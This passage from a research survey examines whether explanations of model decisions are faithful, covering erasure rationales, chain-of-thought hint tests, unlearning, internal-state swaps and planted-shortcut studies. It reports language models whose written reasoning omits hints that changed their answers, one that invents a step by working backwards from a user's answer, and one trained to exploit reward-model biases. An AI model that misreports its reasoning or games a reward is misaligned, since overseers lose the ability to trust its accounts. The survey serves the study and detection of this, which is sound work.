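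All three papers judge success mainly by agreement with human highlights. This fits their stated aim of explaining how texts relate to labels in the data rather than why a particular model gave its answer. By that standard, "." is a bad rationale because punctuation has nothing to do with the appearance of beer. But someone checking the model needs to know if it relies on full stops. A training method that makes rationales look more human helps them only if it also changes what the model relies on.

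### Deciding first and checking afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, in a procedure they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor makes its decision from the full text.
2. The selector picks part of the text as evidence.
3. The predictor runs on that part alone, and the rationale is acceptable only if the decision stays the same.

The predictor makes its decision before the selector runs, so the selector can't pass it a coded label or make the decision for it. Explaining the decision also doesn't reduce accuracy. The predictor must handle incomplete texts, so its training includes randomly highlighted inputs, much as Hase and colleagues trained their models on texts with missing words.

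The procedure guarantees that the predictor reaches the same decision from the selected text alone, but something else may also have contributed to the original decision. Suppose the predictor labels the film review negative because of "Iran", but would also label it negative if it received only "disappointed". "Disappointed" then passes the check, and the reader again doesn't see that "Iran" mattered. The one-word question "did", from Feng and colleagues' experiment with the paragraph about Tesla, would pass too. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the rationale includes all the evidence. The check also doesn't show how the predictor gets from the selected words to the label. It is a sufficiency test that measures whether the label stays the same instead of how far the score falls.

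Many selections can pass, so Jacovi and Goldberg suggest choosing one that explains why the model preferred its label to a particular alternative. The user picks the alternative label and highlights text that seems to support it. If the predictor gives a different label for that text, the predictor doesn't treat the text as sufficient evidence for the alternative. Otherwise, a search finds the smallest addition to the highlighted text that restores the original label.

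In one of the example mistakes, the model classified a news story about a flaw in Siemens phones that might hurt the company's earnings as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, it chose business. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" switched it back to science and technology. A developer could use this result to look for other business stories that the model misclassifies because of a word in the headline, but would still not know why "Users" outweighs a sentence about earnings.

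## What can written reasoning and internal interventions add?

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, a language model can write out steps before it answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it may write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This text, called the chain of thought, does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer, because a model that had memorised the answer could write the same steps. If the text reliably recorded what the model did, nobody would need to infer the steps from a list of words.

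### Planting a hint

One way to check a chain of thought is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then see whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by attributing one of the possible answers to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their chains of thought never gave the added cue as a reason.

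Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version of the test with 12 models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The first three steps are an erasure experiment, since erasing the hint from the hinted question leaves the original question. They identify a cue, and the last step shows whether the stated reasoning includes it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% for individual models.

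Chen and colleagues had used the same six kinds of hint in 2025 and found much lower rates, 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the gap between that figure and Chen and colleagues' 39% to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

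How acknowledgement is defined can change the result a lot. Young scored every case in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second began with a keyword search and counted any match, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgement. For hints that quoted a Stanford professor, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9% by the first method and 97.3% by the second. Presumably many chains of thought mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

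Acknowledgement rates also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that said the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A model can therefore have a high average rate and still rarely report a particular kind of hint. Training can make this problem worse. Young notes that Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

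Some chains of thought that seem to leave out a hint's influence may be accurate, because a model that alternates between two answers can give the hinted one by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change its output. Chen and colleagues correct for such chance changes, but Young's rate doesn't.

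Planted hints are artificial, so models might report their reasons better on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints and still found signs of misreported reasons. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, changing its argument each time to support that answer. Reasoning models did this less often, but they still did it.

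### Comparing stated reasons with actual influences

A planted hint tests a cue that the researcher already has in mind. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead tests all the main concepts in a question. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, 30% of the time. The explanations often mentioned age and skills, but none mentioned gender.

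The method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question and rewrite it with one concept removed or changed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is how much the distribution of answers shifts when that concept is removed or changed, and its explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that cite it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects, so a perfect score is 1.

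One question described a low-income man asking for help with measurements and a rich man checking an oven, and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined, and its explanations always cited what the men were doing. But what they were doing had an effect of only 0.03, while their wealth, which no explanation cited, had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often picked the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people by their social identity. Refusing to judge may be the right behaviour, but the story's ambiguity wasn't the only reason for it.

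Another question described a patient with signs of anorexia and asked for the best long-term treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. They never cited her mental status on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32.

On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The score also doesn't show which influences the explanations leave out. GPT-3.5's explanations more often omitted social bias, while GPT-4o's more often omitted the effect of safety training. Matton and colleagues point out that omitting social bias may be more harmful, even though GPT-3.5 had the highest score. A reviewer therefore needs the list of omitted concepts as well as the average.

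If an explanation leaves out a concept that influenced the answer, one remedy is to change the answer. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) ask a model for an answer and an explanation. A second model then removes from the question every concept that the explanation doesn't credit. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and only this answer is used. In the nursing job example, the new conversation would not mention gender.

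Luo and colleagues tested this on questions with planted hints, using Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The correlation between causal and explanation-implied effects rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57. Much of the method's larger gain follows from its design, because a hint that has been removed from the prompt has no effect and isn't mentioned. On questions about social bias, which had no planted hints, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but hardly changed for Qwen. Qwen credited different concepts each time it answered, so the method kept removing different ones.

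This procedure resembles a select-predict model, with the first explanation as the selector, and it may have the same weakness. In Matton and colleagues' sample explanations, GPT-3.5 cited problem-solving skills when the younger candidate was the woman, and age and experience when the older candidate was. If the second conversation contained only skills in one case and only age in the other, gender would have determined which facts the model saw, even with the candidates' genders hidden. Luo and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model credits the same concepts before and after the removal. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't address explanations that credit a concept that had no effect.

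### Erasing steps of the reasoning

Researchers can also erase parts of the chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied 20 responses, averaging 144 sentences each, that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave to ten difficult mathematics problems. To measure a sentence's importance, they let the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. Of the continuations from before the sentence, they counted only those in which the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning, since a paraphrase would hide its importance.

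One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasonably assumes that each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Deciding to check the leading digit can therefore matter more than the multiplication.

This agrees with the overall results. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the largest effect on the answer, while calculations and recalled facts had less. In a simpler test, Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, and calculations had the largest effect instead. The two results are compatible because the model needs the calculation to answer, but if someone deletes it and lets the model continue, the model will usually redo the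 calculation because the plan calls for it.

Bogdan and colleagues also left each sentence in place but blocked the model from attending to it, then measured how much this changed the predictions for every later sentence. This can show which sentences depend on which. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average), although the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 responses. The researchers expected some difference, because blocking attention measures direct effects while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences.

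In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupted single steps of a chain of thought and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. Steps after the first 70% to 85% of the chain had little or negative effect. The last part of a chain of thought may therefore mostly write up an answer the model has already reached.

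Erasing a model's whole chain of thought doesn't establish how much the model uses it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared two models that had acknowledged influential hints in 89.4% and 54.3% of cases. They expected the first model's answers to depend more on its chain of thought, but hiding the chain changed its answers less than the second model's. They conclude that this measure is unreliable. However, acknowledging a hint and needing the chain to answer are different properties, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. A gradient-based measure did rank the two models as they expected.

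### Removing a step from the model's memory

Deleting a sentence from the page doesn't remove the knowledge behind it. A model that no longer sees "Dallas is in Texas" can still recall the fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove each step from the model's parameters:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and gives an answer.
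2. Further training makes the content words of one step less probable, while limiting changes to the rest of the model.
3. The altered model answers the question directly, without writing any reasoning.
4. If the answer changes, the researchers conclude that the model had been using the information in that step.

They repeated this for every step, starting from the original model each time. Across 16 combinations of four models and four question sets, unlearning at least one step changed between 22% and 71% of the answers. Inserting a mistake into the written chain changed fewer answers in 12 of the 16 combinations. To check for damage, they asked the altered models 20 unrelated questions from the same dataset, and the models gave the same answers as the original model about 95% to 99% of the time.

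Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, object that the training could change the answer regardless of what it removes. They repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model and also made it unlearn irrelevant sentences of similar length. Unlearning the real reasoning steps changed 36.3% of answers, and unlearning the irrelevant sentences changed 22.1%. In one case, a model changed its answer about which object refracts light after unlearning a sentence about how long things take to decompose.

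This is a serious problem for the original measure. A chain counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer in any of five rounds, so a long chain has many chances to pass by accident. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the share of chains counted as faithful rose with the number of steps, for both real and irrelevant sentences. The difference of 14.2 points is still evidence that some steps matter, but they caution that subtracting one rate from the other may not isolate the effect of the erased knowledge. Unlearning the real steps with their words scrambled changed 24.7% of answers, so part of the effect may come from unlearning vocabulary rather than facts.

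### Important steps can still be false

Even a perfect measure of importance would show only that the answer depends on a step, not that the model did what the step describes. As Tutek and colleagues note, extra text gives a model more computation whatever the text contains, so a sentence can help for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a false step in the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't compute that cosine directly. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which leads to 4. The researchers looked inside the model and found that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

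Changing 0.8 to another number would probably change the final answer, so a test of importance would rank that step highly. But the chain of thought presents 0.8 as the value of a cosine, when the model got it by working backwards from the user's answer. Erasing or changing the user's suggestion reveals part of this. When Lindsey and colleagues suggested other answers, the chain of thought consistently ended at the suggested answer, but only evidence from inside the model showed that it had divided the user's answer to get 0.8.

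### Swapping internal states

The basic experiment compares two inputs that differ in one respect. For the question about Dallas, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and record its internal states, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.
2. Run it on the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas, and record those states too.
3. Run the Dallas question again, but replace one internal state with its counterpart from the Oakland run.
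4. See whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento.

The researcher needs to swap an internal state that represents California but not yet its capital. Swapping one close to the output could just insert the word "Sacramento", which would give no evidence about an intermediate step.

To find such states, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that this second step is necessary because features describe what a model represents, but its behaviour depends on how they interact across layers.

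On the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the California features they had found with the Oakland question, the model answered "Sacramento".

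The experiment shows that the model represents Texas and uses it to choose the answer. Erasing words from the question couldn't show this, because the word "Texas" isn't in the question. The model also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so it combines the methods of the two invented machines, using a two-step route and a shortcut at once. The swap doesn't show how much each route contributes on other questions.

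Internal experiments can also find causes in parts of the input that a reviewer wouldn't think to erase. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. One of these biases favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. One feature that represents these biases was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the labels that mark the human's and the assistant's turns. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the unlabelled texts. Suppressing the bias features reduced the model's probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Erasing words from the user's request would probably have missed this cause, because the features depended mainly on the labels.

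The method often fails, though. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They grouped and named the features by hand. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them, so it couldn't show why the model paid attention to the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem.

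### Cues that spread through the network

Swapping states also shows for how many layers a cue's effect stays in one place. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that had learned shortcuts, such as using a water background to recognise waterbirds. They made pairs of pictures, one with the cue and one without. At each layer, they replaced the states at the cue's location with those from the picture without it, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the score disappeared.

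Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 10 with the water and 6 without it. If swapping the background's states at some layer lowers the score to 7, the swap has removed (10 − 7)/(10 − 6), or 75%, of the effect. The swap typically removed most of the effect in early layers, but it stopped working in later layers because the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the network. This happened in 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and the classifier, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

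According to the paper's subtitle, classifiers keep using cues after they are removed, meaning removed inside the network. Erasing the water from the photograph itself still works, and the researchers compare other results against its effect. The finding is a reason not to read a late layer as a map of the picture. A state at the bird's location may already contain information about the water, so activity there doesn't prove that the classifier is using the bird.

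Wang and Lu also used the result to correct the classifiers. For each picture, their system chooses a layer where the cue has not yet spread too far and reconstructs the states as they would be without the cue. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird pictures rose from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.4% when the correction always used the same layer. The system needs the cue's location, so a reviewer must already have found the shortcut.

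### Several internal accounts can fit

An internal experiment can rule out some accounts of a model's steps and still leave more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it can check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and accept either.

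Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then work out what its units do. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for internal states that match its intermediate values. The researcher tests a match by changing a value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agree. Both algorithms they tried on this network passed perfectly, and each matched the network in several places.

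This matters for the Dallas experiment because it relies on similar interventions. The answer "Sacramento" is strong evidence against the idea that the model uses only a stored link from Dallas to Austin, but it doesn't prove that "find the state, then find its capital" is the only description that fits. There are also different kinds of description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions work from the 1990s that sorted a network's internal states into a limited number of types and described its decisions as moves between them, without using circuits.

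These networks were tiny, and the result doesn't show how many accounts would pass the same tests in a large language model. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. An engineer who wants to correct a model's answer about the capital of Texas may need only an account that predicts what the correction will do. Choosing between two accounts has practical value only if they predict different results for some change the engineer might make, and the engineer can then test them by making that change.

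### What the methods require

Most of these methods need more access, computation or expertise than erasing a few words:

| Method | Access | Work involved | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test (Young) | Prompts, answers and the chain of thought | Two runs per question and a judge for the text | The chain of thought leaves out a cue that changed the answer |
| Concept comparison (Matton and colleagues) | Prompts, answers and explanations | 50 responses to each version of a question, and a second model to edit it | Explanations omit influential concepts or cite ones with little effect |
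| Removal and asking again (Luo and colleagues) | Prompts, answers and explanations | Two answers per question, and a second model to edit it | The new answer comes from a prompt without the uncredited concepts |
| Resampling sentences (Bogdan and colleagues) | The ability to continue a partial chain of thought | 100 continuations per sentence | A sentence influences the answer |
| Unlearning steps (Tutek and colleagues) | The model's parameters | Separate training for every step, plus irrelevant steps for comparison | The answer depends on information in a step, if irrelevant steps have less effect |
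| Swapping internal states (Lindsey and colleagues) | The model's internal states | Specialists to find, label and test the states | The answer depends on a particular intermediate state |

The hint test is cheap. Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge all 10,276 cases. Resampling takes far more computation, because a 144-sentence response could need 14,400 continuations, although Bogdan and colleagues stopped resampling once the model had settled on an answer. A customer who can only send prompts to a supplier's model usually cannot use unlearning or swapping.

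Even the hint test depends on how much text the supplier provides. On average, Young found mentions of the hint in the models' working text about 87.5% of the time, and in the final responses that users see about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final responses are shorter, so ordinary summarising may explain some of the gap. But a reviewer who received only GPT-OSS-120B's final responses would have found no mention of the hints that had changed its answers.

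## How often do these rationales expose real faults?

When researchers explain a real model's decisions, they have no known correct explanation to compare theirs with. So they plant a fault by training a model to rely on a cue they chose, then check whether an explanation method finds it. A reviewer has little reason to trust a method that misses a simple planted fault, and even a method that finds it may miss subtler ones.

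### Invented words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the data but aren't legitimate grounds for the decision. They took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and added texts in which invented words determined the label. Here the invented words are #0 and #1, and they worked in three ways:

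- **One word.** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Word in context.** The same rule applies, but only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both words are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The trained models correctly labelled at least 99.7% of the texts with shortcuts. Models that had never seen the invented words got 50%, no better than guessing, so the trained models must have been using those words.

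Bastings and colleagues then ranked the words of each text with LIME, which works by erasure, and with several gradient-based methods. They measured precision, the share of the top one or two words that belonged to the shortcut. The table gives averages over the three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older network that reads a text one word at a time.

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
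|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 erasures | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The length of the gradient was clearly the best method for BERT, but it did poorly on the LSTM. LIME was more consistent, which matters to a developer who doesn't know which gradient method suits a new kind of model. However, LIME needed many erasures. For a single planted word in Wikipedia comments, its precision on BERT was 0.67 with 100 erasures and 0.98 with 1,000. The 50 model calls per review in Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison might therefore be too few to reveal even a simple shortcut.

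A precision of 0.5 on a two-word shortcut can mean that the method always finds one word and ranks the other far down. The reader then sees a real cue but doesn't learn that it works only in combination. Even a perfect result leaves out part of the rule. For the ordered pair, the correct rationale is "#0, #1" whether the model chose label 0 or label 1, so the reader would have to guess that the order matters. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that importance scores show neither the model's logic nor the interactions between words.

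### Altered pictures

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tried a similar test on pictures in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They pasted all their birds onto skies and all their dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs. Given only the backgrounds, the network still chose the matching label 97% of the time. The researchers then scored maps from 15 methods by their similarity to an ideal map that gives all the importance to the background, with 1 meaning identical. LIME and an estimate of Shapley values, which both work by erasing parts of the input, scored 0.59 and 0.58, so erasure had no advantage here over plain gradients, which scored 0.62.

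In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object that the ideal map may be wrong. They found that a network trained on those pictures could also classify the animals without the backgrounds, so a map that gives some importance to the dog may be correct.

In their own test, a network can do well only by using a planted cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned each photograph one of two labels at random. They then altered every photograph that had been given one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. A network that ignores the alteration would be right only half the time on average, so a network with an accuracy above 95% must be using it. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 reached that level.

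If *F* is the region that the alteration can affect and *a*ᵢ is the importance of pixel *i*, the measure of success is

share in *F* = Σ |*a*ᵢ| over the pixels in *F* / Σ |*a*ᵢ| over all pixels

The share of importance given to the regions that are informative about the label should be close to 100%. SHAP, the best of five methods, averaged 69%, with regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. A map with random scores would get about 40%, so SHAP was well above chance but still gave nearly a third of the importance to pixels unrelated to the label. LIME, the other erasure method, and the three gradient-based methods did worse.

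The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that one was missing. A network can recognise the unaltered photographs by the missing watermark, but an erasure method works by covering parts of the picture, which can easily hide a watermark but is unlikely to create one. A reviewer who asks why the network chose the label without the watermark may therefore get a misleading map.

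Zhou and colleagues also tested attention and select-predict models on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, although the models were more than 97% accurate. The select-predict models, RNP and HardKuma, did much better. Both selected the articles almost perfectly, except that HardKuma tended to pick the first few words when it had to make the shortest selections.

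In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The selections were still almost all articles, but RNP in particular missed some that mattered and included some from the other half. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model used articles throughout the review.

### Faults that the user doesn't suspect

In these tests, the researchers knew which words or pixels to check, so the tests did not show whether a person without that knowledge would notice the fault. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality assurance testers for an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of gradient-based map. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

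Testers gave a model that relied on backgrounds a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the kind of map, and a sound model 3 or 4. Most testers of the first model said the map didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see the predicted breeds were wrong. This may not apply to tasks where testers can't judge the predictions themselves.

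Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then studied people who did not know what to look for. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they did the reverse of erasure, adding the cue to pictures without it and requiring the prediction to change to the class paired with the cue more than 85% of the time.

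The study tested four gradient-based methods and no erasure methods. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map that highlights only the tag. But a sound network's maps of the same X-rays scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though that network ignored the tag. A reviewer could therefore blame a model for a fault it doesn't have. All four methods also did poorly at showing when a network relied on the blurred background.

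The biggest difficulty arises when reviewers look only at X-rays without the tag, because a map can't highlight something that isn't in the picture. Erasure would have the same problem, so reviewers need to include inputs from every hospital or other source that might add its own marks.

In a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, researchers warned some participants about possible misleading cues. Without a warning, people who saw gradient-based maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5 and the sound model a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The maps therefore made people somewhat more doubtful of the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Among people who saw the maps, a warning didn't lower the faulty model's rating of 3. The only group that rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2, had received a warning and used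 a method that measures the influence of a concept chosen in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective even when the user doesn't know the cue. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation. But neither study by Adebayo and colleagues gave people erasure rationales, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about how useful such rationales would be.

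### Faults that came with the data

Erasure has helped people deal with a fault that nobody planted. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts. The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects. The posts contained headers and authors' names that predicted the group but were no use elsewhere.

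The researchers trained another version after removing many of these features. It scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone who relied on the usual test would have chosen the worse classifier. They then showed explanations of both classifiers to people recruited online, who knew something about religion but weren't machine learning experts. Each person saw up to six important words for each of six posts. People were good at identifying the better classifier, and did better with LIME than with a method that removes words one after another until the prediction changes.

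Other participants marked words that the worse classifier shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages. These faults were easy to recognise once they were listed, because a reader can see that an author's name has nothing to do with a post's content.

A fault in the reading test MultiRC was harder to work out. Each example has a text, a question and a possible answer, which the model must judge true or false. The questions are supposed to require facts from several sentences. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, trained a model that judges each sentence separately and uses its most confident judgement. Its rationale is therefore a single sentence, chosen by the model itself rather than by erasure afterwards.

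Such a model should do badly on questions that need two or more sentences. But it was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 67.7% for BERT with the whole text and 57.2% for always choosing the more common label. This result showed that something was wrong with the test, but the individual rationales didn't show how the model did this well using one sentence.

Glockner and colleagues compared many of the sentences selected as rationales with the questions and answers, and found that the model tended to choose "true" when the sentence shared many words with the answer. They then built a classifier that used only two numbers, the sentence's word overlap with the question and its overlap with the answer. Its F1 was 58.1 out of 100, compared with 67.3 for BERT. The rationales supplied the data, but the researchers had to propose a rule and test it separately.

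Ordinary BERT probably used similar shortcuts. Its F1 was 93.3 on questions that three single-sentence models all answered correctly, but 11.8 on questions that all three got wrong. Some questions may be easier than others, but 11.8 is far worse than guessing, so the models seem to have been making the same mistakes.

The researchers also ran an erasure test on BERT by removing the sentences that people had marked as evidence. BERT then recognised only 28.4% of the true answers but still 81.8% of the false ones. It seems to have answered "false" whenever it found no support for the answer. As with the missing watermark, no part of the text can serve as a rationale for "false".

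### Chest X-rays

Hospitals position patients differently and add different text to their X-rays, so a network may learn to recognise where an image came from instead of the disease. This matters most when sick and healthy patients come from different places. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined systems that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately. They used explanation methods to show that the systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The systems also failed when tested in new hospitals.

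DeGrave and colleagues drew their evidence from both importance maps and generative networks, which produce artificial images, according to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. A second kind of evidence is useful because maps of X-rays can be wrong in ways a reader won't notice. For example, *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) points out that some methods compare an image with an all-black one. Such a method would treat black pixels in an X-ray as unimportant, even though they can indicate a fracture.

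Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven types of map were consistently worse than radiologists at locating ten common conditions. For Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, the gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

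This study measured agreement with radiologists, not faithfulness to the network. If a network recognises pneumonia by a hospital's tag, a faithful map will highlight the tag and score badly, while an unfaithful map that highlights the infected part of the lung will score well. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes trusting the second map as confirmation bias, in which people see a map highlight what they would have looked at and conclude that the network used it. The low scores show that these maps locate disease poorly, but not how often they reveal a shortcut.

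### Predicting what the model will do next

If the important words convey the model's rule, seeing them should help people predict its answers on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One model classified sentences from film reviews, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

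In one of the two tests, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, they predicted whether an edit to the input would change the model's answer, with and without an explanation of the original answer. The models' right and wrong answers appeared equally often, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true label.

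LIME improved accuracy on the income records by 11.3 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. On film reviews, it improved accuracy by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error of ±9.6 points, so the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit for text. The difference may arise because every income record has the same fields, so a weight for education in one record is informative about the next, while a new review contains different words.

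In one example, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but classified the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME had listed three of the words that changed, but their weights were too small to suggest that the edit would matter. After students had seen one of the study's five kinds of explanation, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

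On film reviews, students gave LIME the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 7, for showing why the model made its decision, but it barely helped them predict the model's answers. The researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Adebayo and colleagues describe a similar result for images. In work by Alqaraawi and colleagues, importance maps improved people's understanding of a classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its answers on new pictures.

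### Would looking at test examples have been enough?

One objection to importance scores is that a developer could find the same faults without them, by looking through test examples and noting which features go with which answers. The scores describe only how a model handles the inputs it receives, and the developer can already see those inputs and the model's answers.

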